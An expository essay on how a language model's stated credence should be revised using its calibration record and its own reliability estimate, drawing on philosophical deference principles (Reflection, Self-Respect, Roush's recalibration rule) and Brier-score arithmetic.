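# How a learned model should weigh its calibration record against its own assessment of its reliability

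## What does a model weigh when it judges its own reliability?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary words. Like a weather forecaster, it can attach a probability to an answer. People who know the right answers can then count how often its answers at a given probability were correct, which gives the model a calibration record. The model can also judge its own reliability without this record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who has just settled on a diagnosis of embolism when someone points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. Nothing about the patient has changed, but she should probably be less confident, though it is not obvious by how much. A model has a similar problem when it must set a probability using both its calibration record and its own assessment of its reliability.

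Suppose a model gives one of its answers a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) of 0.90. On scored questions, its answers at that credence were right 75% of the time. When someone asks how reliable it is on such questions, without showing it the scores, it answers 85%. The numbers are invented, and the record is long enough that the 75% is not due to chance. What credence should the model now have in its answer?

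Taking the mean of the three numbers, 0.833, is a poor way to combine them because they don't all measure the same quantity. Averaging suits something like three thermometers in one room, which all measure the same temperature and err independently by about the same amount. Here, the 0.90 is the model's credence in one proposition, say that a certain treaty dates from 1648, and it rests on whatever evidence the model has about the treaty. The 75% is how often the model was right on past answers it gave that same credence, which may have nothing else in common. The 85% is the model's own unchecked estimate of that frequency.

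The average can rise even when nobody has learned anything more about the treaty. Suppose the model habitually wrote 0.97 wherever it now writes 0.90, on exactly the same answers. Its record would still be 75% and its self-assessment could still be 85%, but the average of the three numbers would rise to 0.857.

### Odds, conditional credence and the calibration curve

A credence function, C, assigns a credence to every proposition under consideration. The conditional credence C(A | B) is the credence in A supposing B is true, and it equals C(A and B) divided by C(B). If a model has credence 0.20 that it will give its next answer with 0.90 confidence, and credence 0.15 that it will do so and be right, then its credence that the answer is right, given that its confidence is 0.90, is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75.

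The odds on a proposition with credence p are p/(1 − p), which gives 9 to 1 for a credence of 0.90, 3 to 1 for 0.75, and about 5.7 to 1 for 0.85. The natural logarithms of these odds, called log-odds, are 2.20, 1.10 and 1.73 respectively. Log-odds are useful because evidence multiplies the odds by a factor (how much likelier the evidence is if the proposition is true than if it is false), and so adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the starting credence. On this scale, the drop from 0.90 to 0.75 cuts the model's confidence exactly in half. The scale also raises another problem for averaging, because the mean of the three log-odds corresponds to a credence of 0.842, not 0.833, and nothing in the case favours one scale over the other.

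The 75% is one point on a calibration curve. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid groups the days on which a forecaster gave rain about the same probability, then plots the proportion of those days on which it rained against that probability. A well-calibrated forecaster's plot follows the diagonal. Our model is right 75% of the time when it states 90% confidence, so it is overconfident by 15 points at that level. It might still be underconfident at 60%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the size and direction of the error often vary with the level of confidence, so a correction learned at 90% may not apply at other levels.

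### Calibration and accuracy

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and almost useless. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster gives 100% on the wet days and 0% on the dry ones. Another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half of the days with a 50% forecast, but only the first helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella. Dawid has the same worry about a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain. A language model could likewise be calibrated on any test where it gets, say, 60% of the questions right, by stating 0.60 for every answer. The user would learn the model's overall accuracy but not which answers to check.

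To tell such forecasters apart, we need to score each answer individually. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. At a credence of 0.90, a right answer scores (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one scores (0.90 − 0)² = 0.81.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the credence it actually has. Suppose the credence is p and the report is x. The expected score is

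p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when x = p. Since no other report does as well, the rule is strictly proper. Not every plausible score has this property. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth instead of its square, a forecaster with credence 0.75 would expect to lose 0.375 by reporting 0.75 and only 0.25 by reporting 1, so the score would reward exaggeration.

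Foster and Hart explain that the Brier score, averaged over many forecasts, splits into two parts. The calibration score is the squared gap between the stated credence and the observed frequency. The refinement score is the variance of the outcomes among forecasts with the same credence, and it is low when the forecaster sorts cases well. In the rain example, the two calibrated forecasters have Brier scores of 0 and 0.25. A forecaster who gives 75% on wet days and 25% on dry ones is badly calibrated but scores 0.0625, far better than the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%. These forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly, so anyone with the record can correct them by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%.

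For the model's answers at 0.90, the calibration part is (0.90 − 0.75)² = 0.0225 and the refinement part is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, for a total score of 0.21. The model's stated probability of 0.90 implies an expected score of 0.09. The table shows the average score the model would have received on the same answers if it had stated a different probability.

| Announced credence | Average Brier score | Part due to miscalibration |
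|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (as stated) | 0.2100 | 0.0225 |
| 0.85 (self-assessment) | 0.1975 | 0.0100 |
| 0.833 (mean of the three) | 0.1944 | 0.0069 |
| 0.75 (record) | 0.1875 | 0 |

The self-assessment is useful here because moving to it removes more than half of the avoidable loss. The mean does slightly better, but only because it is closer to 0.75.

Whether a slightly more accurate credence matters depends on what it is used for. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that the split into calibration and refinement holds for every proper scoring rule, and that every decision under uncertainty generates such a rule, with the loss from acting on the forecast as the score. Suppose a user gains 1 by relying on a right answer, loses 4 by relying on a wrong one, and gets 0 by leaving the answer alone. Relying on the answer is worthwhile only if the credence is above 0.80. At 0.90 the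 user relies on it and loses 0.25 per answer on average, because only three in four are right. Credences of 0.85 and 0.833 lead to the same choice and the same loss, so for this user the compromise is exactly as bad as the original overconfidence, and only a credence below 0.80 would help.

The best single number for the whole class of answers at 0.90 is 0.75, but it may not be the best number for the treaty answer. Suppose that half of the answers in the class concern well-documented events and are right 95% of the time, and that the other half are right 55% of the time. The class average is still 75%, but a model that told the halves apart and stated 0.95 and 0.55 would lower its Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.1475. Jessica Hullman made the general point in a 2024 post on a Columbia University statistics blog that calibration is enough for trusting a prediction only if one has nothing else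 to go on. The model also has the question itself. A self-assessment could, in principle, do some of this sorting if it differed from answer to answer, but not if it were a flat 85% for the whole class.

### Deferring to another function

What is missing so far is a rule that connects a number like 75% to what one should believe about this answer. Philosophers and statisticians have mostly looked for it among principles of deference, which share a simple form. Let q be a proposition and let R be the reference function, the credence function whose values one takes as a guide. To defer to R is to have credences such that

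C(q | R(q) = x) = x.

Given that R has credence x in q, one's own credence in q is x. If one is unsure of R's credence, one's credence in q is the average of R's possible credences, each weighted by one's credence that it is R's actual credence.

DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, defines an expert as someone whose probability you would adopt unchanged. He suggests you would do so if you thought the expert had all of your relevant information, perhaps more, and handled it as you would with the right training. Some statisticians call such an expert "well calibrated", which is confusing because Dawid uses calibration to mean a match between forecasts and frequencies. DeGroot's definition describes the listener's attitude to the expert. Much of the difficulty with self-assessment lies in getting from a match with frequencies to a reason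 for adopting the forecast unchanged.

The best-known principle of this form concerns chance. David Lewis argues in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) that if you are sure a coin is fair, you should be 50% confident that a toss will land heads. This holds even if you learn that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, provided you somehow stay sure that the chance is 50%. Lewis calls the general rule the Principal Principle. If X is the proposition that the chance of A is x, and E is any admissible evidence compatible with X, then a reasonable initial credence function C has C(A | X and E) = x.

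The restriction to admissible evidence matters a good deal here. Evidence is admissible, roughly, if it bears on the outcome only through the chance. A reliable witness's report of how the coin landed is therefore inadmissible, and so is what the crystal ball shows in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, since it reliably depicts the future. (Lewis later gave up the principle in favour of a variant.) Similarly, if our model found the treaty in a reference work after stating 0.90, the 75% would have little left to contribute.

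Lewis also works through a case in which you are unsure of the chance. You have credence 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, or 62%. Averaging is justified here because the values are rival hypotheses about a single quantity, each weighted by your credence in it.

The principle does not apply directly to the treaty. For Lewis, chance changes with time, and once something has happened its chance is 1 from then on. So the chance that the treaty dates from 1648 is already 1 or 0, though the model's information does not settle which. The 75% is not a chance either. It is a frequency, and the frequency of heads in a series of coin tosses can differ from the chance of heads on each toss. Some other function has to take the place of chance, and there are three serious candidates.

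One choice for R is the model's present self. With R = C, the formula becomes C(q | C(q) = 0.90) = 0.90. A coherent model that is certain of its own credences satisfies this automatically, because supposing something it is already certain of changes nothing. It therefore gains no information by deferring to itself. DeGroot remarks that someone who acts as their own expert just gets their prior probability back, so the model's credence stays at 0.90 whatever its calibration record.

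A model has more reason to defer to a later or better-informed self. Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection (1984) requires that one's present credence in q, conditional on one's future credence in q being x, also be x. For a model, the future self might be the same system after it has consulted a source or reasoned for longer. But the principle is sound only to the extent that the later self is reliable. Ulysses knew that the Sirens would enchant him, so he was right not to defer in advance to the judgements he would make while listening to them.

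The remaining candidate is a calibration function estimated from data. Its only input is the model's credence about the treaty, and it returns the matching frequency, in this case 0.75 for a credence of 0.90. To defer to it is to recalibrate, replacing the stated credence with the value on the curve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives this from the Principal Principle, on the assumption that the principle extends from chance to other kinds of objective probability. It adds that a calibration curve is more practical to defer to than an ideally rational agent, because the curve can be measured, while enough ideally rational subjects for a study would be hard to find. The model's evidence about the treaty still counts, since it produced the 0.90 and so determines which point on the curve applies.

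On this third choice, the 85% is the model's own estimate, made without data, of the calibration function's value at 0.90. If the model had 60% credence that the value is 0.75 and 40% credence that it is 0.85, Lewis's arithmetic would give a credence of 0.79 in the answer. The stated 0.90 is not a third term in that sum unless the model also gives some credence to being well calibrated. The Principal Principle does not determine the 60% and 40% weights.

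## Must a credence function endorse its own credences?

If a model replaces its credence of 0.90 about the treaty with the 0.75 on its calibration curve, it treats its own credence as needing correction. Several well-known principles seem to forbid this, because they require a credence function to endorse its own later values, or even its present ones. Some philosophers have thought this requirement as basic as the axioms of probability. If they were right, a model could not rationally believe that it is overconfident.

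### Reflection and the later self

With C₀ for one's credence function now and C₁ for one's credence function at some later time, Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes van Fraassen's Reflection as

C₀(q | C₁(q) = r) = r.

One's present credence in q is then a weighted average of the credences one might have later.

For one kind of agent, it is a theorem that the credence function endorses its own credences. Suppose a model has credence 0.5 that the treaty dates from 1648 and is about to consult a source that will either confirm or deny the date. The source is right 80% of the time, whether the date is right or wrong. The model's credence that the date is right and the source confirms it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Its credence that the date is wrong and the source confirms it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. So its credence in the date given a confirmation is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80, and by the same reasoning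 its credence given a denial is 0.20.

Now suppose the model is certain that it will update by conditioning, which means adopting the credence it already had conditional on what it learns. Then it will end up at 0.80 in exactly the cases where the source confirms the date. Supposing that its later credence is 0.80 is therefore the same as supposing a confirmation:

C₀(q | C₁(q) = 0.80) = C₀(q | confirmation) = 0.80.

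The weighted average also comes out right, since 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50.

The general proof works the same way. The propositions the agent might learn must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. Several of them might lead to the same later credence r in q. The agent's current credence in q conditional on each of these is r, so its credence in q conditional on at least one of them being true is also r. Briggs calls the result Qualified Reflection. It holds for an agent who knows its own present conditional credences and is certain that it will condition on its evidence and that this evidence will be true.

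### When the later self is worse off

Most of the counterexamples involve someone who lacks one of those certainties. Briggs describes Christensen's example of a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Knowing that you are about to take it should not make you 99% confident now. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will soon forget the meal. You will remember only that you have spaghetti on 10% of evenings, so your later credence that you had it tonight will be 0.10, but that is no reason to doubt now that you are eating it.

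In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn proposes the reverse principle for cases of forgetting, so that the later self defers to the earlier one. He admits that neither direction covers someone who gains evidence while their judgement gets worse. That person would have to work out what they would have concluded from the evidence if their judgement were unimpaired.

Expecting to lose confidence in a hypothesis can be a reason to be less confident now, rather than a counterexample to the reflection principle. Briggs considers a scientist at a small-town university who has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but who knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that she should lower her credence before the contrary evidence arrives if she expects that evidence to be true and not misleading,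 and expects to respond to it properly.

Briggs's repair for the other cases is to subtract the expected error:

C₀(q | C₁(q) = r) = r − D_r.

D_r is how much you expect r to exceed the credence that your later evidence supports, given that you end up at r. Suppose your magician friend Persi is going to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% certain that he knows, but he is so persuasive that you will believe him completely whether or not he does. If he says heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he has guessed correctly. Your credence in heads, given that you will be certain of it, should therefore be 0.95, so D_r is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.

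The same correction works for the model and its source. Suppose the model overreacts, moving to 0.90 after a confirmation and 0.10 after a denial. A later credence of 0.90 still indicates a confirmation, which supports only 0.80, so D_r is 0.10. After a denial, D_r is −0.10. The two later credences still average 0.50, the model's present credence, so checking whether its credences drift on average would not reveal the overconfidence.

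Distorted Reflection follows from the axioms of probability alone, because D_r is defined as the gap between r and the conditional credence on the left. The principle is therefore safe, but the size of the gap has to be determined some other way. D_r can be zero even for someone who expects to make mistakes. If they think they are as likely to overrate their evidence as to underrate it, by similar amounts, they don't know in which direction to correct and should follow Reflection.

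### Self-Respect

The overconfidence in the treaty case is in the model's present credence, so the more relevant principle is the one with no time gap:

C(q | C(q) = x) = x.

*Epistemic Self-Respect* (Christensen 2007) gives this principle its name. It seems harder to deny than Reflection. You can easily distrust the credences you will have after taking a drug, but if you think your present credence is too high, it is hard to see why you haven't already lowered it. Van Fraassen called the same-time version uncontroversial.

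To prove that a coherent agent with perfect knowledge of its own credences satisfies this principle, Christensen divides that knowledge into two conditions. Confidence requires the agent to be certain, for any proposition and any number, either that its credence in the proposition equals that number or that it does not. Accuracy requires those certainties to be correct.

1. Let y be the model's credence in the date, conditional on its having credence 0.90 in the date.
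2. A conditional credence only has a value if the condition has credence above 0. By Confidence, the model's credence that it has credence 0.90 is either 0 or 1, so it must be 1.
3. By Accuracy, the model's credence in the date really is 0.90.
4. Conditioning on something already certain changes nothing, so y is just the model's credence in the date.
5. Therefore y is 0.90.

If a model treats itself as overconfident, its credence in a claim, given that its credence in that claim is x, will be lower than x. This is incoherent if the model knows its own credences perfectly, and slightly imperfect knowledge does not help much. Christensen imagines planning a walk in London with credence 0.8 that it will be sunny. He suspects himself of optimism, so his credence in sun, given that his credence is 0.8, is only 0.6. He is also 90% sure that his credence is 0.8. Coherence then requires his credence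 in sun to be 0.9 × 0.6 plus 0.1 times some number between 0 and 1. The result must lie between 0.54 and 0.64, so his actual credence of 0.8 is incoherent.

This arithmetic does not depend on the credence being Christensen's own. He points out that if his wife's credence happened to be close to his, and he was confident and correct about what it was, he could not coherently think hers far too high either.

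He nevertheless rejects Self-Respect as a general requirement. Suppose reputable psychologists tell him that, like many people, he may have a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. Even if he does, the probability that he is the Messiah must be less than one in a million, since millions of other people would have the same credence. This violates Self-Respect, but it is coherent as long as he doubts that he really has that credence.

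There is also a betting argument for Self-Respect, which Christensen thinks fails. Suppose your credence in A, given that your credence in A is 0.5, is only 0.1, and you are 20% sure that your credence in A is 0.5. A bookie who knows your credences offers three bets, each of which you consider fair when you take it:

- You win £0.80 if your credence in A is 0.5, and lose £0.20 if it is not.
- If your credence is 0.5, you lose £9 if A is true and win £1 if it is false.
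- Only if your credence is 0.5 does the bookie offer the third bet, on which you win £5 if A is true and lose £5 if it is false.

If your credence is 0.5 you lose £3.20 whether or not A is true, and otherwise you lose £0.20. But the bookie can guarantee a profit only by knowing your credence, which you don't know. Losing money to someone who knows more than you about the subject of the bet does not show that you are irrational. Briggs reaches a similar conclusion about van Fraassen's betting argument for Reflection. That argument exposes what Briggs calls self-doubt, the suspicion that one's own credences are or will be incoherent, which may be reasonable.

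Perhaps, then, we should give up the assumption of self-knowledge. Roush (2016) argues in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* that coherence does not require it. Following Frank Ramsey, she takes a degree of belief to be a disposition to act, and people can be wrong about their dispositions, as experiments on bias in hiring suggest. A model could also be wrong about its own if it wrote 0.90 but then turned down bets that are good at any credence above 0.80. But this does not much help a model correct itself, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, useful self-correction requires a fairly accurate idea of what one's beliefs are.

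### Can one believe oneself to be an anti-expert?

Roy Sorensen defines an anti-expert about a proposition as someone who believes it when it is false, or does not believe it when it is true. You can easily think this of someone else. But if you believe that a treaty dates from 1648, and you know that you believe it, you cannot consistently think that you are an anti-expert about the date. Either your belief would have to be false, which contradicts what you believe about the treaty, or you would have to lack the belief, which contradicts what you know about yourself.

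Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, extend this to degrees of belief. They distinguish an unreliable faculty, which does not track the truth very well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to give wrong answers. They also prove limits on how mistaken one can reasonably think one is. As Christensen explains, they measure inaccuracy by the Brier score and assume that a rational agent is coherent, certain of its own credences and reasonably accurate about them.

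If a model knows that its credence in an answer is x, its expected Brier score is x(1 − x), which is never more than 0.25. It therefore cannot expect to do worse than a forecaster who says 0.50 every time. A credence of 0.90 in the treaty answer implies an expected score of 0.09, so the model cannot keep that credence and also accept its actual score of 0.21 as its expected score for that answer.

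Even mild doubts about one's own credences can be incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who is more than 99% confident of a proposition but also gives more than 5% credence to being confidently wrong about it. If they know how confident they are, they are in effect giving more than 5% credence to the proposition being false, which is incoherent with being more than 99% confident that it is true.

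Christensen retells Egan and Elga's story of a geologist who looks up the track record of a Professor Z, concludes that Z is an anti-expert in geology, and then discovers that she is Z. Egan and Elga say she should revise her opinions until she is no longer an anti-expert. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roush objects that this leaves her without a reason to revise, since she would then think only that her past self was an anti-expert. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, also objects, giving cases in which real people become more rational by thinking of themselves as anti-experts.

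Roush, in *Second Guessing*, argues that the problem lies in how Egan and Elga represent unreliability. She uses a separate function, Pr, for objective probability, and writes the claim that the model is right 75% of the time at 0.90 as

Pr(q | C(q) = 0.90) = 0.75.

Under the axioms for the credence function C, a proposition about the model's own reliability is like any other proposition about the world, such as one about the weather. A model that keeps a credence of 0.90 while nearly certain that the objective probability is different violates Lewis's Principal Principle, which ties credence to objective probability, but Roush maintains that it does not violate the axioms.

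This seems to me only partly right as a reply, because the arithmetic of the London walk applies here too.

If the model follows the Principal Principle, its credence in the date, given the reliability claim, is 0.75. If it is also 95% sure of the claim, coherence requires an overall credence in the date between 0.7125 and 0.7625. It can stay at 0.90 only by disregarding what it believes about its own reliability.

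What Roush's representation does provide is a coherent way to reach the lower credence. Suppose that before seeing any scores, the model has 10% credence that its reliability at 0.90 is 3/4, and 90% credence that it is 11/12, or about 92%. Its credence in the date is then 0.10 × 3/4 + 0.90 × 11/12 = 0.90, which is perfectly coherent even if the model knows that this is its credence. If it then learns that the figure is 3/4, conditioning takes it to 0.75. Egan and Elga are right that a coherent agent cannot stay where it was, and Roush can explain what moves it. (She goes on to build a general rule for recalibration from the same formula.)

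The example also shows that a coherent model's credence has to equal the reliability it expects of itself. Our original model stated 0.90 but estimated its accuracy on such questions at 85%. It was therefore incoherent even before it received a score, unless it had some reason to rate the treaty answer as more likely to be right than its usual answers at 0.90.

### Dawid's theorem and a poor record

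Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* contains a theorem that seems to make matters worse. A coherent forecaster that learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that its forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. Whenever it forecasts 0.90, its credence in the event is 0.90 given everything that has happened so far. Its credences therefore give the difference between outcome and forecast an expected value of zero each time, and it must be certain that the average difference will shrink to zero if the forecasts go on forever. The same holds for any selection of occasions that does not depend on outcomes still to come.

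Every coherent forecaster of this kind has that certainty, including the badly calibrated ones, so it is no evidence of good calibration.

Suppose the forecaster was bound to say 0.90 on each of 100 occasions, and was right on only 75 of them. It would have assigned a probability of less than 1 in 50,000 to a result that bad. Even so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, Dawid's result implies that the forecaster must not revise its credences because of a finite record, however strongly the record suggests miscalibration. Each forecast was already conditional on all the earlier outcomes. If 75 out of 100 ought to have lowered the next forecast, the forecaster's conditional credences would have lowered it, and any further correction would conflict with them.

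How bad this is depends on the credences the forecaster started with. If it gave no credence to being unreliable, it must attribute the whole record to bad luck. But suppose someone scores the uncorrected 0.90 judgements of the model that started with 10% credence that its reliability was 3/4. Each wrong answer triples the odds that its reliability is 3/4 rather than 11/12, and each right answer multiplies them by 9/11. After 20 answers, 15 of them right, its credence in the lower figure is 57% and its credence in the next answer is 0.82. After 40 answers, 30 of them right, they are 94% and 0.76. The model has learned from a poor record by conditioning alone, and Dawid's theorem now applies to its corrected forecasts.

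A language model that has fixed parameters and never sees its scores does not meet the theorem's feedback condition. It cannot make this correction unless someone gives it its calibration record.

### Restricted and unrestricted Self-Respect

Roush thinks that Self-Respect seems both undeniable and open to easy counterexamples because people confuse two versions of it. Unrestricted Self-Respect is

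C(q | C(q) = x and r) = x,

where r is any statement about probabilities on which one has an opinion. Restricted Self-Respect requires C(q | C(q) = x) = x only if no other such statement is relevant to q.

She illustrates the difference with a witness to a murder who is 95% confident that John did it. The witness then learns of psychological research showing that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Unrestricted Self-Respect requires the witness to stay at 95% whatever the research shows. Restricted Self-Respect rules out losing confidence merely because one notices how confident one is, so it does not apply here, since the research is relevant.

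In the treaty example, let r be the claim that the model's reliability at 0.90 is 3/4. The unrestricted version requires the model's credence in the date to be 0.90 even given r. It would therefore rule out the coherent credences that allowed the model to learn from its record, and no set of scores could correct the model.

Christensen's derivation does not support the unrestricted version. If the model is certain that its credence is 0.90, adding that fact to r changes nothing, so C(q | C(q) = 0.90 and r) equals C(q | r). Coherence allows this to be 0.75 as long as the model is not certain of r. A model can therefore know its own credences perfectly and still be open to evidence that they are too high.

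The restricted version is a weak requirement. A model that has no information about its reliability has no reason to move from 0.90 just because that is its current credence. But once it has any relevant estimate of how often it is right, even an unchecked one of 85%, the restricted version no longer rules out moving from 0.90.

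## How should a calibration record change a stated credence?

A model that has seen its scores needs to know how far to move from 0.90. Roush's answer is a rule she calls Cal:

C(q | C(q) = x and Pr(q | C(q) = x) = y) = y.

Suppose a model's credence in q is x, and the objective probability of q when its credence is x is y. Under the rule Cal, its credence in q should then be y. If x is 0.90 and y is 0.75, the model's credence in the treaty's date should be 0.75. Cal only links credences held at one time. If the model also updates by conditioning, it should change its credence to y when it learns the values of x and y. Roush calls this second rule Re-Cal.

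### Deriving the rule

Roush derives Cal from the Principal Principle, extended from chance to any objective probability. In the treaty case the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose the model's credence in the date is 0.90.
2. Suppose also that the objective probability of the date, given that the model's credence is 0.90, is 0.75.
3. Together, these seem to make the objective probability of the date 0.75.
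4. By the extended Principal Principle, the model's credence in the date, given that its objective probability is 0.75, should be 0.75.

Step 3 has a gap, because a condition can be dropped (philosophers say "discharged") only if it is objectively probable as well as true. Suppose it rained last night, and the probability of a wet street given rain was 0.95. The probability of a wet street could still have been only 0.40 if rain was unlikely. Roush's 2009 paper meets this requirement by assuming that, given that the model has a credence of 0.90, the objective probability of its having that credence is certain to be 1.

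The argument needs a kind of objective probability on which the model's credence is settled but the treaty's date is open. If the credence is settled because the model has already formed it, the date is settled too, because the treaty is also in the past. The date should then get a probability of 1 or 0, not 0.75.

Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, avoids the problem by starting from a principle of Peter Vranas's:

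C(q | B and Ch(q | B) = y) = y.

Here Ch is chance and B is another proposition. The principle becomes Cal if B is the proposition that the model's credence is 0.90 and objective probability replaces chance. The probability stays conditional throughout, so there is nothing to discharge. Roush says that nobody has objected to Vranas's principle. But Cal is then a special case of the argument's premise, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who already doubted Cal.

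The 2009 derivation also assumes that self-knowledge is imperfect. If the model were certain that its credence is 0.90 and that its reliability at 0.90 is 0.75, Cal would require its credence to be both 0.90 and 0.75. The 2017 paper assumes only some uncertainty about either the credence or the reliability. This weaker assumption covers a model that knows its own credence but still has to learn its reliability. After the model moves to 0.75, knowing that its earlier credence was 0.90 does not conflict with its new credence.

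A language model may need even less self-knowledge than this to use its calibration record. Scorers group its answers by the credence it wrote, so it only has to know which number it wrote. If it wrote 0.90 but would bet as if its credence were 0.70, the record for answers marked 0.90 still applies.

### What the stated credence still does

The model's judgement about the treaty still matters when the record is applied, because its stated credence determines which point on the curve is used. Suppose the model's answers are right 68% of the time at 0.60, 72% at 0.75, and 88% at 0.97. If better evidence about the treaty had led it to state 0.97, the corrected credence would have been 0.88 instead of 0.75. The rule therefore differs from calibrationist views that set a credence by one's expected reliability alone.

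On the same curve, a credence of 0.60 should rise to 0.68. According to Roush, psychologists find that people tend to be overconfident at high confidence and underconfident at low confidence, so corrections in both directions should be common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that evidence about one's reliability can make it rational to be "emboldened". In the extreme case, someone whose beliefs were always false would be an excellent source, because one could believe the opposite of whatever they said.

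These corrections require the full calibration curve, because a single calibration score is compatible with infinitely many curves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its notes. If the record shows only that a model's credences are typically off by ten points, there is no way to tell whether to raise or lower a particular one. The model should also apply the curve only once to each answer. The 72% accuracy was measured on answers for which the model originally stated 0.75, so it does not apply to a credence that became 0.75 through correction.

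The same rule would apply if the 0.90 were someone else's credence. Roush imagines a friend, Alice, who has credence 0.9 in a claim but is right only half the time when she is that confident. If you know nothing else about the claim, your credence should be 0.5. Alice's having red hair would count just as much as her belief if it were as good a sign that the claim was true. Roush thinks you should treat your own credence the same way, as a reading from an instrument, and calls this the Reverse Golden Rule.

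### When the curve is uncertain

So far we have assumed that the model has an exact figure for its reliability. More often it has only a short record, or none, and Roush extends the rule to these cases with Jeffrey conditioning, a way of updating when the evidence leaves one uncertain which possibility is true. One averages the credences one would have under each possibility, weighting each by one's new credence in that possibility.

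Her example is a pilot who is 99% sure that she has enough fuel for another fifty miles. She then sees that she is flying at 10,500 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair judgement without the person noticing. Suppose this leaves her 50% sure that her calculation was reliable. If it was, her credence should stay at 0.99. If it wasn't, she has no idea how wrong she might be or in which direction, so Roush averages over everything from 0 to 1 and gets 0.50. The pilot's new credence is

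0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.745.

If the pilot were 70% sure that she was unreliable, her credence would be about 0.65. A pilot whose credence started at 0.70 would drop only to 0.60 on the original evidence, and one who started at 0.50 would stay at 0.50.

Much depends on the 0.50 in the second term, which comes from the pilot's ignorance about the kind of mistake she might have made. Our model knows more than that. Suppose it has credence 0.6 that its reliability at 0.90 is 0.75, and credence 0.4 that it is well calibrated. Its credence in the date should be

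0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.81.

If the model had used the pilot's 0.50 for the case where it is miscalibrated, its final credence would have been 0.66. So the size of the suspected error matters, as well as its likelihood.

For a single decision, an average of this kind is all one needs. Suppose the earlier user gains 1 from a right answer and loses 4 from a wrong one. Relying on the answer loses 0.25 on average if the model's reliability is 0.75, and gains 0.50 if it is 0.90. Weighting these results by 0.6 and 0.4 gives an average gain of 0.05, the same as a credence of 0.81 gives. Some philosophers still object to such averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint, made about a related principle, that averaging forces a person who is unsure which credence is rational to adopt one precise value.

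A split of 60 to 40 suits only a model with almost no record, since new scores change the weights. If a model began evenly split between an accuracy of 0.75 and one of 0.90, then got 75 answers right out of 100, the odds would favour 0.75 by about 10,000 to 1.

### Weighing the self-assessment against the record

Cal does not specify how to arrive at y. Roush intends y to be an agent's estimate of its own reliability given everything relevant it knows, so it can draw on both the self-assessed 85% and the scores. The method below illustrates one way to combine them and is not part of her theory. It treats the self-assessment as if it were a second, small record.

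Let m be the self-assessed reliability, and let k be the number of scored answers it is worth. If the real record has r right answers out of n, the estimate is

(km + r)/(k + n).

The self-assessment gets a weight of k/(k + n), where n is the number of scored answers in the record and k is the number of answers the self-assessment counts as. The record gets the rest of the weight. If the model puts its reliability, m, at 0.85 and k is 20, the self-assessment counts as 17 right answers and 3 wrong ones. If the record shows 75% right over 100 scored answers, the estimate is (17 + 75)/120, or about 0.767.

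| Record at 0.90 | Weight of the self-assessment | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 right of 5 | 0.80 | 0.840 |
| 75 right of 100 | 0.167 | 0.767 |
| 750 right of 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.752 |

This average leaves out the 0.90, unlike the mean of all three numbers. It combines two estimates of how often answers with a stated credence of 0.90 are right. Actuaries use a similar weight when they combine one customer's few claims with the claims of customers in general to set a premium.

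The formula follows from conditioning if the model's initial uncertainty about its accuracy is a Beta distribution. This distribution is described by two numbers that act like counts of right and wrong answers, and each scored answer adds 1 to the matching count.

Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, tested the same idea on programs that sort images and texts into categories. Such a classifier gives each answer a score, which can be read as its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The researchers wanted to estimate a classifier's accuracy in each category when they could check only a few answers. They used its average score as a prior, an estimate made before checking any answers, and gave it the weight of two checked answers.

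On a set of images with 100 categories, two checked answers per category gave a typical error of 30.7 percentage points when the prior ignored the classifier's scores and 15.0 when it used them. With ten checked answers per category, the errors were 13.3 and 10.9, so the scores helped much less. The classifier was not well calibrated, especially in the categories where it made more mistakes, so even a flawed self-assessment can be useful when there are only two checked answers to go on. However, these were image and text classifiers from before today's language models, and their scores are not the same as a language model's answer when asked how reliable it is.

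### How many answers is a self-assessment worth?

The result depends on the choice of k. Ji and colleagues set k to 2 in all their experiments on accuracy. *DIAG* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate how often questions on a mathematical topic yield useful training data. It calls k the prior sample size and also fixes it at a small constant.

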